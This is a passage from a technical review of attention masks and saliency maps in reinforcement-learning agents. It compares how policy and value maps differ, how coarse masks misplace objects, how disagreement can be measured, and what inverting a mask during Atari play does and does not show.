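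In a reaching task with a simulated robot arm, adding unfamiliar distracting objects cut APRiL's performance by 11%, compared with 51% without the alignment. Training requires a second agent, access to the simulator's state, and object outlines. The critic never sees an image, so there is no value map over the image. The policy mask highlighted only every other link of the robot arm, because the position of a hidden link can be inferred from its neighbours. A loss that rewards sparse masks can therefore hide parts of the image that matter to the task but repeat information available elsewhere.

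### A separate map for each output

Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Action Q-Transformer*, went further than a single policy map and gave every action its own. Their agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, so it has no separate actor. A convolutional network reduces four stacked frames to a 7 × 7 grid. An encoder applies self-attention to the 49 cells, and its output F goes to a branch that estimates the state value. A decoder then takes one learned query per action and computes

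attention = softmax(Q_act · Fᵀ / √d) · F

where Q_act holds the action queries and d is their length. The softmax gives each action 49 weights, which form that action's map. The result goes to a second branch that estimates the advantages, and the agent combines the two:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (1/n) Σ A(s,a′)

with n the number of actions. In Breakout, the map for "Right" was bright to the right of the paddle and the map for "Left" was bright to its left. An observer can therefore compare the chosen action with one the agent rejected, which a single policy mask does not allow.

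The encoder map is less clearly a value map. The decoder reads the encoder's output, so anything the advantages need must first pass through the encoder, and one loss, on the combined Q, trains both. Features can also bypass the encoder's attention because it adds its input to its output. The formula changes what V means. The corrected advantages sum to zero, so V equals the average of the action values, with bad actions counting as much as good ones. In the invented game with the lamp lit, removing the rock raises that average from 5 to 6, but raises the state value of the agent that avoids the rock only from 5.76 to 6. The rock is therefore likely to look more important on the encoder's map than it is to the expected score. V matches the average less closely in the actual agent, which predicts a distribution of returns over 51 levels instead of one number.

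Itaya and colleagues compared the Action Q-Transformer with Rainbow, the Q-learning agent it builds on, on 17 Atari games. The Action Q-Transformer scored higher in some games, including Bowling and Breakout, and lower in others, including Seaquest and Fishing Derby. They then added a loss that pulled its action values towards those of a trained Rainbow agent, with a weight that fell to zero halfway through training. This version beat Rainbow in Seaquest, Fishing Derby and Beamrider but did worse than the plain version in Bowling and Breakout. Someone adopting the design may have to train a Rainbow agent first and then try both versions on each game.

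Newer actor-critic agents also give the actor and critic separate attention, though not always over images. In *SelectLight* (2026), which controls traffic lights, each network has its own encoder and its own attention over a list of candidate signal plans. A softmax turns the actor's attention scores into action probabilities, so its attention map is also its policy. The critic uses its attention weights to average the plans' features, but it also receives their unweighted average, so a plan with almost no weight can still influence the value.

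*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) applies attention across the agents in a team, with a similar asymmetry. The actor receives only the attention output, a deliberate choice to make the policies collaborative, while the critic also receives the original features. In both systems, the critic's attention accounts for less of its output than the actor's does. A builder who wants a value map as complete as the policy map can leave the bypass out of both branches, as Mask-Attention A3C does with its plain product.

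The actor and critic can be separated earlier, with a complete network for each output. Even then, the critic influences the actor through the games played in training. When Garcin and colleagues added a training objective to a separated critic, the actor's features often shifted in the same direction as the critic's, though less. Some of these objectives improved the critic's predictions but made the agent play worse. A loss that makes only the value mask sparser could therefore change the agent's behaviour, so its designer should compare scores with and without it.

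### Maps for an agent that is already trained

All of these attention layers and masks require retraining the agent, which doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one. In *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022) avoided this by adding attention after training. They trained a Q-learning agent to steer a robot around furniture, froze its weights, and attached a small attention branch to its convolutional layers. They trained the branch by ordinary classification, using the frozen agent's chosen action (forward, left or right) as the label. Averaging the branch's feature maps gives the heat map. The agent's performance can't change, because the branch feeds nothing back into it.

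The map also depended on the robot's next waypoint. When Maruyama and colleagues kept the frame fixed and moved the waypoint from 45° left to 45° right, the bright area moved from furniture on the left to furniture on the right. Deleting the bright regions also reduced accuracy faster than deleting random regions or those picked by VisualBackProp, an existing method that merges a network's feature maps. Still, the branch is a second classifier that predicts the agent's choice from the same features. If a chair and a doorway always appear together, the agent may turn because of the chair while the branch predicts the turn from the doorway.

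Maruyama and colleagues left actor-critic agents to future work, but the extension is simple. One branch would learn to reproduce the full set of action probabilities, and another would learn to reproduce V(s). The second branch should copy the frozen critic's estimates, because if it were trained on the game's rewards as a new critic, its mask would explain the new critic's estimates instead. A new critic would be useful for finding out what predicts the frozen policy's score.

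Rewards can also train a mask directly. Saulières describes a 2024 method that compares the reward the policy obtains from the original state with the reward it obtains after masking. A mask trained with this loss keeps whatever the policy needs to play well, which in the invented game does not include the lamp.

### Using the critic's attributions to train the actor

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, made the value explanation part of the actor. Their method, RSA2C, works on short lists of state variables such as angles and speeds. It computes a Shapley value for each variable, which is the average change in the critic's estimate when that variable joins every possible subset of the others. These attributions become the weights wᵢ in a measure of how similar two states are:

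κ(s,s′) = exp(−½ Σ wᵢ (sᵢ − s′ᵢ)²)

The actor chooses its average action by comparing the current state with stored ones. If two states differ by 1 in a single variable, their similarity is 0.14 when that variable's weight is 4 and 0.995 when it is 0.01. The actor can therefore respond sharply to a variable with the larger weight and hardly at all to one with the smaller weight. A separate advantage critic uses the same weights. Li and colleagues left the value critic unweighted because weighting it would make its estimates depend on attributions computed from those same estimates.

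RSA2C averaged −140 over ten runs on a pendulum-balancing task. With equal weights for all variables, it averaged −693. Returns on this task are negative and closer to zero is better, so the learned attributions clearly helped. The method assumes that variables important to the value are also important to the action, which may not be true. If one variable records only which side the rock is on, its Shapley value is zero in the invented game, and its weight falls to a small minimum. The actor would then treat "rock on the left" and "rock on the right" as almost the same state. Extending the method to images would require a way to group pixels, because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable.

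### Explaining an action or a low value

The main options for image-based agents compare as follows:

| Design | What depends on the map | What trains it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attention of Mott and colleagues | Policy and value | Both losses | Further tests to assign maps to outputs |
| Input mask of Grooten and colleagues | Policy and action values | Critic's loss | Varied images during training |
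| APRiL's image mask | Policy | Action value and target map | Simulator data and a second agent |
| Action Q-Transformer, encoder | Value and advantages | Loss on Q | Mixed meaning |
| Action Q-Transformer, decoder | Advantages, one map per action | Loss on Q | No separate actor |
| Branch on a frozen agent | Only the branch's own prediction | Agent's chosen actions | May use different cues |
| One mask per branch | One output each | Mostly that output's loss | New training run |

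Suppose the ship in the invented game steers right, with a rock on the left and the lamp dark. Explaining why requires comparing right with left. If a Q-learning agent is acceptable, the Action Q-Transformer's decoder provides a map for each action. In an actor-critic agent, a mask in the policy branch is the better choice, read together with each cell's contribution to the action scores. In a simple case, the rock's cell would lower the score for left by 1 and raise the score for right by 1, relative to their average, and that difference of 2 produces the 88% probability of steering right. If the agent is already in use and no one may retrain it, a branch on the frozen network is a reasonable substitute, provided that covering the rock also changes the agent's own choice.

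Someone else may ask why the critic rates the same frame at only 2.76. Answering that requires a mask in the value branch, trained on the value loss, with no bypass. A map shared with the actor would mix in the rock, and the Action Q-Transformer's encoder would average over actions the agent avoids. The observer again needs each cell's contribution to V as well as the mask.

Even the contributions may show nothing at the lamp, because a dark lamp may produce no features. Mott and colleagues point out that saliency maps made by disturbing the image have the same problem, since they can't show that a decision depends on something absent. The remedy is to compare the frame with a similar one that the critic rates highly. If the lamp's cell adds 3 when lit and 0 when dark, subtracting the lit frame's contribution map from the dark frame's gives −3 at the lamp and 0 at the rock.

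## Reading the two maps where they differ

### Laying a coarse mask over the frame

A viewer has to enlarge a mask before laying it over the game frame, usually by stretching its grid evenly to fit. This can put a bright spot beside the object that caused it, because neighbouring cells usually depend on overlapping patches of the frame, but the stretched cells don't overlap.

Pham and Cangelosi, in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), worked out the error for a single convolutional layer. Suppose its filter is L pixels wide and moves S pixels at a time across a frame W pixels wide. After stretching, each cell has a width of

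U = S / (1 + (S − L)/W)

Cell m, counting from 0 at the left, depends on a patch L pixels wide. A pixel at distance l from the left edge of that patch appears on the map too far to the left by

D = m(S − U) + l(1 − U/L)

A negative D means the map shows the object too far to the right. The same formula gives the vertical error. With an 80-pixel frame and an 8-pixel filter that moves 4 pixels at a time, the grid has 19 cells, each 4.2 pixels wide after stretching. The first cell depends on the leftmost 8 pixels, but the map shows it over the leftmost 4.2. An object at the right edge of those 8 pixels therefore appears 3.8 pixels too far left. The error is just as large at the right side of the frame, but in the opposite direction, and it is zero in the middle.

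Many networks add a border of zeros around the frame, which changes the error. For example, three layers of 3 × 3 filters, each with a one-pixel border and a step of two pixels, turn an 80 × 80 frame into a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell depends on 15 × 15 pixels, but the stretched mask shows it as an 8 × 8 block in the lower right corner of that area, so bright spots appear about 3.5 pixels too low and too far right. Centring each spot on the pixels it depends on removes this error.

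The cells still overlap after centring. In the same network, up to four cells depend on any one pixel, so a mask can mark an object through any of them. This matters more than displacement when comparing two masks. The policy and value masks of Mask-Attention A3C lie on the same grid, so stretching shifts both by the same amount. With overlap, however, the policy mask may be bright in one cell and the value mask in the next, even though both cells respond to the same object. A difference of one cell is therefore weak evidence that the two outputs use different things.

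The same reasoning applies to a comparison with the four attention maps of Mott and colleagues. In Space Invaders, Pham and Cangelosi found one of these maps shifted to the top left of the enemies and another to the bottom left. Their formula gives the same displacement for every map on a grid, so it cannot explain shifts in two directions. The maps more likely weight different cells that all respond to the same enemies.

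Pham and Cangelosi address this with the Interpretable Feature Extractor, which computes its mask from patches that don't overlap. Its first filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and moves 3 pixels at a time, and its second covers 2 × 2 cells and moves 2 cells at a time. An 84 × 84 frame becomes a 14 × 14 grid in which each cell depends on its own block of 6 × 6 pixels. When S equals L, the formula gives D = 0 everywhere. Two small fully connected layers turn the features at each cell into a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the features are multiplied by these weights. Ordinary overlapping layers come after the mask.

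Those later overlapping layers seem to improve play. Pham and Cangelosi trained Rainbow agents on 57 Atari games and reported median and mean scores relative to human players. The full extractor reached 944% and 157%, a conventional network with attention reached 955% and 146%, and a version without the later layers reached 896% and 134%. The evidence that the maps are more accurate comes from looking at examples, and Pham and Cangelosi did not measure how far the bright spots lie from the objects.

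They also built an A3C version and showed its maps on eight games. It has one mask, placed before the actor and critic split, so its map shows position accurately but can't separate the policy from the value. To get both accurate positions and separate maps, a builder could compute a policy mask and a value mask directly after the non-overlapping layers and give each branch its own overlapping layers and memory. The masks would then depend only on the current input, so with a single frame neither could respond to a ball's direction. A stack of frames would supply the direction, but Pham and Cangelosi found that a stack also leaves a trail on the mask behind every moving object.

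### What the two maps showed

Itaya and colleagues describe the masks of their 2021 agent in three games:

| Game | Policy mask | Value mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Bright around Pac-Man, then on the remaining cookies, which Pac-Man went on to eat | Bright over the whole screen at the start, over less of it as the cookies disappeared |
| Space Invaders | Bright around the agent's cannon and on the invaders it then shot | Bright on all the invaders, over a smaller area as their number fell |
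| Seaquest | Bright on the oxygen gauge when oxygen was low, dark there after the submarine had refilled | Bright along the whole gauge when it was nearly full, over less of it as it emptied |

In all three games, the state value fell as the bright area of the value mask shrank.

The Seaquest masks fit the difference between advantage and value well. When the oxygen gauge is full, no action depends on it, but a full gauge still means more time to score, so it should appear only on the value map. When oxygen is low, going up is much better than any other action, so the gauge should appear on the policy map too.

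The shrinking value masks are weaker evidence. A mask that lit up wherever the screen showed any object would also shrink as invaders disappeared or the filled part of the gauge shortened. This explanation works less well for Ms. Pac-Man, where the mask darkened after the cookies were gone even though the maze walls remained. Itaya and colleagues also chose the frames as illustrations, and for ordinary play they discuss the policy mask and the value mask on separate examples. An appendix shows both masks over time in all six games but gives no measure of how much they differ.

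Greydanus and colleagues found similar differences in saliency maps, which they made by blurring parts of the frame. They watched three episodes of 2,000 frames with the actor's map in one colour and the critic's in another. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien while the critic's still highlighted another that the agent had just destroyed. The critic's map moved to the new target when the agent fired at it. Both maps were often bright just above the ship, where incoming fire or a clear shot would be visible.

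In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces along the top and scores quickly. The critic's map was nearly blank before the agent began its tunnel. Twenty frames later, the map was bright at the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. Across successive stages of training, the critic's saliency came to concentrate on the upper left corner, while the actor's concentrated on the ball and paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the regions most salient to the actor are generally "very different from those of the critic".

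The tunnel hardly appeared on the actor's map, which is surprising because the agent has to aim at a tunnel to dig it. The agent may always tunnel on the left, so that it can aim without checking the wall. Or the actor may have relied on its memory, since Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the newest frame and anything the LSTM had kept from earlier frames was still available.

### Four patterns and their rival explanations

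The examples fall into four patterns:

| Pattern | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared region | The area above the ship in Space Invaders | The region affects both the choice of action and the expected score |
| Policy only | The ball and paddle in Breakout | The region separates good actions from bad ones and changes the expected score less |
| Value only | A full oxygen gauge in Seaquest | The region changes the expected score by about the same amount for every action |
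| One map lagging | The next target in Space Invaders | The region affects one output earlier than the other |

Each pattern can also arise for other reasons, such as a difference in scale between the masks. Larger features can make up for a dimmer value mask, so a region that both outputs use may look as if only the policy uses it. Comparing each cell with other cells of the same mask, and then checking its contribution to the output, helps avoid this mistake.

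A difference in scale can also make one mask seem to lag behind the other. Suppose an object appears and the policy mask in its cell goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.8 over three frames, while the value mask goes from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.4. If the viewer counts a cell as bright above 0.5, the policy mask seems to respond in the second frame and the value mask never does. Yet both masks have completed two thirds of their rise by the second frame. Measuring when each mask passes the halfway point of its own change avoids this mistake.

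Mask-Attention A3C computes both masks from the same features at every frame, so the value mask never has older information than the policy mask. If it really lags, it would have to put more weight on channels that change slowly. In the saliency maps, the lag could come from the game. Before the agent fires, one alien is as good a target as another, so removing any one of them makes little difference to the expected score. The actor has to choose a target earlier, to move under it.

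Information can also travel across the grid before it reaches a mask. A ConvLSTM with 3 × 3 filters passes information to neighbouring cells at every frame, so something in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid can influence the features in the opposite corner eight frames later. The policy mask could therefore be dark on the oxygen gauge while the actor reads the oxygen level from other cells. The two masks could also be bright in different places because they select different copies of the same information.

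Finally, the difference may be specific to one training run. Two agents trained in the same way start from different random weights and play different games, so they may learn to use different parts of the screen. Ms. Pac-Man agents in two studies differed in this way, although their designs also differed. Itaya and colleagues' policy mask was bright around Pac-Man, but several partly trained agents in Greydanus and colleagues' study ignored both Pac-Man and the ghosts. They seemed to infer Pac-Man's position from the corridors, which change appearance as the dots disappear.

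If one agent's value map marks the score display and its policy map does not, that difference may be a fact about that agent even if no retrained copy shows it. Retraining matters for the broader claim that actors and critics in this game use different regions.

### Testing "the property of the game"

Itaya and colleagues conclude that the policy mask shows the area that contributes to the action and the value mask shows the area that expresses "the property of the game". Their examples fit the claim about the policy mask, but the claim about the value mask is harder to judge because they don't define "the property of the game".

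V(s) depends on how the particular agent plays, so it is not literally a property of the game, which would be the same for every agent. The saliency maps also suggest that what matters to the critic's estimate depends on what the agent is doing at the time. The critic's map in Space Invaders was bright on an alien that the agent was about to hit, and in Breakout it was bright on a tunnel that the agent was digging. Even the cookies in Ms. Pac-Man stopped being bright once Pac-Man had eaten them.

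The policy map is more accurately described as marking regions that help to choose between actions, and the value map as marking regions that raise or lower the score the agent can expect from its own play. This could be tested on the Seaquest agents that have only one mask. Neither learned to surface, so oxygen limited how long each could play but had little effect on which action it took. The value-only agent's mask should therefore be bright on the oxygen gauge, and the policy-only agent's mask should be dark there. If the policy-only agent's mask were also bright there, the cause would be something other than the decision to surface. Itaya and colleagues trained both agents but did not report whether their masks were bright on the gauge.

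They also describe oxygen, cookies and invaders as sources of score, but oxygen sets how long the submarine can keep scoring. The mask can't show this difference.

### Measuring disagreement

Illustrative frames can show that two maps differ somewhere, but they cannot show how much the maps differ overall. Take a policy mask with four cells, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), and a value mask (0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.7). Four common measures are:

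- **Correlation** compares how far each cell lies above or below its own mask's average. It runs from −1 to 1.
- **Rank correlation** does the same after replacing each brightness with its position in the order from darkest to brightest.
- **Top-k overlap** takes the k brightest cells of each mask and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either set. Here the policy mask's top two are cells 1 and 4, and the value mask's are cells 3 and 4. They share one cell out of three.
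- **Kullback–Leibler divergence** first divides each mask by its sum, giving shares p and v, and then computes Σ p log(p/v). It is 0 for identical shares and has no upper limit.

Changes that have little to do with disagreement affect the measures differently. The middle column below shows the measures after lowering the value mask's bias by 2.3, which changes the mask to (0.04, 0.01, 0.47, 0.19) but keeps the order of its cells. The last column shows them with the original bias and 96 added background cells where both masks are 0.1.

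| Measure | Original masks | Lower value bias | 96 background cells added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.09 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| Top-two overlap | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.08 |

Atari screens often have large empty areas, so a high correlation may show only that both masks are dark where nothing happens. Top-k overlap avoids both problems in this example, but it ignores everything outside the brightest cells and depends on the choice of k. It also needs a comparison with chance. On a grid of four cells, two random pairs of cells overlap by 0.39 on average, so 0.33 would be unremarkable. On a grid of 100 cells, the average would be only about 0.01.

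Comparing objects instead of cells also reduces the trouble with neighbouring cells that respond to the same thing. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce a set of saliency maps to one number per object, in four steps:

1. They collect 50 frames in which every object of interest is visible and no two overlap, and they label the pixels of each object.
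2. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, to find the units in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output.
3. They trace each of those units back to the pixels and add up the relevance within each object.
4. They weight each unit's result by that unit's share in the output, add the results and average over the frames.

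The list of numbers is the agent's attention profile. A profile for Breakout, for example, has entries for the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display. Every agent receives the same frames, so differences between profiles come from the agents and not from the situations they reached.

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, are actor-critic methods, and the other two, DQN and QR-DQN, learn action values. They computed the distance between every pair of profiles and ranked the distances from smallest to largest. A test called ANOSIM then compares pairs from different groups with pairs from the same group:

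R = (average rank between groups − average rank within groups) / (M/2)

where M is the number of pairs. R is 1 when every distance between groups exceeds every distance within them, and close to 0 when the grouping makes no difference. With the algorithms as groups, R ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in the DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents.

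Retrained agents resembled one another far more than they resembled agents trained with another algorithm. This makes it less likely that differences between object-level maps are due only to chance variation in training. But the A2C and PPO profiles came from a layer that the actor and critic share, so the study doesn't show whether the actor and critic outputs differ.

### A noise floor from retrained agents

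The same approach can test whether policy and value maps differ by more than chance. The builder trains several copies of the agent with different random seeds and runs them all on the same recorded frame sequences. The sequences must be whole because each agent's masks depend on its memory. For each agent, the builder then averages each mask over the cells of each object and divides by the total, which gives a policy profile and a value profile.

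The distance between the policy profiles of two retrained agents sets a noise floor, as does the distance between their value profiles. It is fairer to compare this floor with the distance between one agent's policy profile and another agent's value profile than with the distance between the two profiles of a single agent. A single agent's profiles share a trunk, which tends to make them alike, so the distance between them might not exceed the floor even when the outputs really differ.

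Suppose two policy profiles differ by 0.5 on average, as do two value profiles. If a policy profile and a value profile from the same agent differ by 0.4, the outputs seem to use the same objects. But if they differ by 0.7 when they come from different agents, the outputs do differ systematically, and the shared trunk was hiding part of the difference in the same-agent comparison.

ANOSIM can turn this into a test with "policy" and "value" as the two groups. The builder swaps the two labels within randomly chosen agents and recomputes R to see how often chance gives an equally large value. Five agents allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of swaps. Swapping every label leaves the groups unchanged, so only 16 combinations are distinct and the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. With six agents, it falls to about 0.03. Itaya and colleagues trained each of their agents five times per game,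 one fewer than this test needs to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the masks across those five runs would still have shown whether the policy and value masks differed in the same way each time.

### What the actor and critic encode

Measurements inside networks give another reason to expect the two maps to differ, and suggest how each map should change over time. Garcin and colleagues measured how well a network's features reveal whether two frames are consecutive. Compared with a shared network's features, a separate critic's features held 324% more of this information and a separate actor's held 96% less.

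The definitions of value and policy explain the direction of this result. The value of a state is the average of the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so successive values are closely linked. The best action, however, can change completely from one frame to the next. In Garcin and colleagues' assembly-line example, an agent accepts or rejects parts, and the ideal actor features for one part contain no information about those for the next.

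A value map should therefore tend to change gradually, while a policy map may change abruptly. This could also explain why a value map lags behind the policy map. It gives some support to Itaya and colleagues' later claim that the value mask shows a characteristic of the game "considering the time series", which they based on a few frames after adding a full oxygen gauge to the screen. Garcin and colleagues' result covers 16 games, but it concerns separate networks. In Mask-Attention A3C, both masks start from the same features, so they can specialise less.

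The separate actor and critic differed much less in how much information about state value their features contained. The critic's features contained 41% more than the shared network's, and the increase for the actor was only slightly smaller. An object that matters mainly to the expected score may therefore still appear on the policy map, because the actor's features encode it even when the action does not depend on it.

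Raileanu and Fergus tested whether an actor needs one kind of information that critics use, the number of steps left in a level. They trained a discriminator network to predict which of two frames came first from the actor's features for those frames. At the same time, they trained the actor's features to make this prediction as uncertain as possible. On unfamiliar Procgen levels, the agent scored 164 with this extra training and 162 without it, where ordinary PPO scores 100. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so discouraging the actor from encoding its progress through the level did no measurable harm.

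The critic depends on that information much more. In one Ninja level, the value estimate of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line as the agent approached the goal. The value estimate of a PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't rise this way, and neither did the advantage estimate of an agent with separate networks. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that the first PPO agent had memorised details of individual levels that revealed how many steps remained.

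This suggests another reading of the value mask in Ms. Pac-Man. The remaining cookies are worth points, but their number also shows how far the level has progressed. A critic could use them to track that progress, and the mask would look the same. If the critic treats cookies as points, removing one close to Pac-Man should lower the value estimate more than removing one far away, because the discount factor reduces the value of later rewards. If it uses them to track progress, the removed cookie's position should hardly matter.

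Training on many levels should weaken such clocks, because the details of each level become harder to memorise. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each game. Agents trained on more levels did better on unfamiliar ones, but their value estimates were less accurate. A value map from an agent trained on a few fixed levels is therefore more likely to mark scenery than one from an agent trained on thousands.

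### Predicting behaviour from the masks

In their 2024 paper, Itaya and colleagues surveyed users on predicting the agent's behaviour and concluded that the masks are highly interpretable. Successful predictions would show that people can use the masks, which is valuable, but they would be weaker evidence that people understand the agent, because viewers can guess many actions from the game alone. For example, a viewer who sees a cannon directly under an invader can guess "Attack" without any mask.

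A survey therefore needs a group that predicts from the game alone. Another useful group would see masks from a different agent. If that group did as well as viewers with the correct masks, the bright spots would be helping by drawing attention to important objects, not by revealing what this agent uses.

An earlier survey by Greydanus and colleagues tested 31 students with and without saliency maps. The students watched videos of two Breakout agents that played almost identically. One had learned to copy its moves from hint pixels at the top of the screen, and the other had to rely on the game. Without the maps, 35% correctly chose the second agent as the more robust. After watching the same videos with the maps, 58% did. Some of the improvement could come from practice, since the students saw the videos without maps first, but many explained their change of mind by pointing to the hint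 pixels.

Asking viewers to predict the agent's actions tests the policy mask much better than the value mask, since the agent doesn't use the state value to choose an action. A survey about the value mask should ask about the critic's estimate instead. For example, viewers could see two Seaquest frames that differ in oxygen level and number of enemies, and say which one the critic rates higher. If they answer no better with the value mask than without it, the mask has not helped them understand the estimate.

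## Inverting a mask during play

Itaya and colleagues changed the policy mask while the agent played to test whether the agent depends on it, since a survey can show only whether people are able to use a mask. They reasoned that an unchanged score would mean the mask contributes nothing to the agent's actions, and a sharp drop would mean it contributes a lot.

### The procedure and the scores

The test requires no retraining. At every frame the network computes its policy mask M as usual, and the tester replaces it with

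M_inverse = 1 − M

before it multiplies the policy branch's features. A cell at 0.9 drops to 0.1, and a cell at 0.1 rises to 0.9. Itaya and colleagues compared the mean score over 100 episodes with the agent's normal mean and with the mean of an agent that chose its actions at random. They tested the agent with both masks and the agent with only a policy mask, in each case the best of five training runs, so each result comes from a single network. Itaya and colleagues had already made a check of this kind on the policy-only version of 2020. For the later Action Q-Transformer, Itaya and colleagues reported only scores and heat maps.

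These are the mean scores of the agent with both masks:

| Game | Normal | Inverted | Random play | Published fall | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 99.71% | 0.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 | 96.34% | −1.1% |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 | 97.80% | 1.5% |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 | 95.81% | 3.0% |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 | 92.54% | 6.3% |
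| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 | 99.09% | 14.4% |

The published fall is the drop as a percentage of the normal score. It is hard to compare between games because random play earns something too. Replacing the agent with random play would count as a fall of 99.8% in Breakout but only 95.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The last column, which is not in the paper, avoids this by measuring both scores from random play:

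share left = (inverted − random) / (normal − random)

By this measure, inversion removed almost all of the agent's skill in four games, and somewhat less in Beamrider and Fishing Derby. Results were similar for the policy-only agent, which kept between 0.2% of its skill (in Breakout) and 13.3% (in Fishing Derby).

However, random play does not necessarily give the lowest score to expect. In Ms. Pac-Man, the inverted agent did worse than random play, and its best episode reached only 410 points, compared with 1,080 for the random agent. Losing all information about the screen would not by itself make an agent worse than random. The inverted features may have made the agent repeat a few actions, such as steering into a wall. Repetition could also explain the Fishing Derby results, where the two inverted agents had nearly the same mean score (−75.7 and −74.7) and the same best score (−49).

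A tester could check this by playing 100 episodes for each action, repeating only that action throughout. If one action scores about −75 in Fishing Derby, the 14.4% may not reflect any remaining skill.

### The 99% fall in Fishing Derby

Fishing Derby has the largest surviving share in the table but also the second-largest published fall. These figures conflict because scores in this game can be negative, so a percentage of the normal score makes little sense. The score drops from 34.3 to −74.7, which is 109 points, or 318% of the normal score.

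Itaya and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 99.09%, but adding 75.7 to both scores, which raises the inverted one to 1, reproduces it:

- inverted: −74.7 + 75.7 = 1
- normal: 34.3 + 75.7 = 110
- fall: (110 − 1) / 110 = 109/110 = 99.09%

This calculation is a reconstruction, but it also gives the paper's other three percentages for the game. The policy-only agent's mean gives 113.2/114.2, or 99.12%, and both agents' best scores give 90/91, or 98.90%.

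If the reconstruction is right, a drop of d points always becomes a fall of d/(d + 1), which is close to 100% for any sizeable drop:

| Inverted score | Drop in points | Fall by this formula | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.3 | 10 | 90.9% | 92% |
| −29.4 | 63.7 | 98.5% | 50% |
| −74.7 (actual) | 109 | 99.1% | 14% |
| −93.1 (random play) | 127.4 | 99.2% | 0% |

Inversion hurt the agent badly in Fishing Derby, as shown by its drop of 109 points out of a possible 127. The published fall of 99% is not evidence of this, because an agent that kept half of its advantage over random play would still show a fall of 98.5% by the same measure.

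### What a large fall supports

The falls show that the policy branch depends on its mask. If training had left the mask close to 0.5 everywhere, inverting it would have changed almost nothing.

Itaya and colleagues conclude more than this, namely that the bright area of the policy mask is useful for choosing actions that earn a high score. That may well be true, but inversion is a poor test of it because it dims the bright cells and opens the dark ones at the same time. In the 2021 agent the combined effect has a simple form, since only one fully connected layer follows the mask. For a given action, let N be the sum of all the cells' contributions under the normal mask, O the same sum with the mask set to 1 everywhere, and b the output layer's bias. The action's score before the softmax is then

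- normal mask: b + N
- inverted mask: b + O − N

The inverted score therefore depends on O, which includes whatever the dark cells would contribute if they were open. In the invented game with the rock on the left, "right" leads "left" by 2, which gives an 88% probability of steering right. Ignoring the biases, inversion could do any of the following:

| Lead of "right" with mask fully open | Lead after inversion | Probability of steering right |
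|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |

All three agents behave identically under their normal masks. They differ only in what lies behind the dark cells, which normally has little influence.

Inverting a mask can make the score collapse even when the mask has no information about location. If a policy mask is 0.9 in every cell of every frame, inversion cuts all contributions to a ninth. The lead of 2 shrinks to 0.22, and the agent steers right only 56% of the time, so its score would collapse. If the mask were 0.1 everywhere, the heat map would be just as uniform, but inversion would multiply the lead by nine. The agent would then steer right almost every time, and the test would suggest that the mask is irrelevant.

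The trade-off between mask and feature size causes a similar problem in a single cell:

| Agent | Feature | Mask | Passed on normally | Passed on after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

If these agents are otherwise the same, they play identically until someone inverts their masks. Agent A then plays as before, while agent B receives a signal at nine times its usual strength. The size of the drop in performance therefore depends partly on how training happened to split the signal's strength between masks and features.

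Experiments on language models show that such differences arise in practice. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) trained text classifiers in several ways, then replaced their attention weights with shuffled or equal ones. Some training methods made the classifiers much more fragile to these changes while leaving their normal accuracy about the same. The paper treats whether a high weight marks an important word as a further question.

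A drop in score after inverting a mask also doesn't show that the game requires one. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) tests whether attention is needed by training a baseline from the start with equal attention weights. On three text classification tasks, the baseline did about as well as the model with learned attention, and the paper argues that attention cannot explain a result if the model doesn't need it. The corresponding baseline for Atari is the unmasked agent, which learned Breakout at least as well as the agent with both masks, even though inverting the mask of a network trained with one reduces the score to 1.8 points.

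### Features the network never met

Part of the fall probably comes from unfamiliar input rather than lost information. In a cell with mask value M, inversion makes the features (1 − M)/M times their normal size, which is 9 times for M = 0.1 and 99 times for M = 0.01. Training would have done little to make such features harmless at full strength, because the mask had always kept them small.

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) illustrates how much unfamiliar attention weights can lower a model's score. On one language task, equal attention weights lowered the score by 10.4 points when the model had also trained with them, and by 29.4 points when the tester imposed them only after training. Training with equal weights therefore avoided almost two thirds of the larger drop. A tester who saw only the 29.4-point drop would greatly overestimate how much the task needs selective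 attention.

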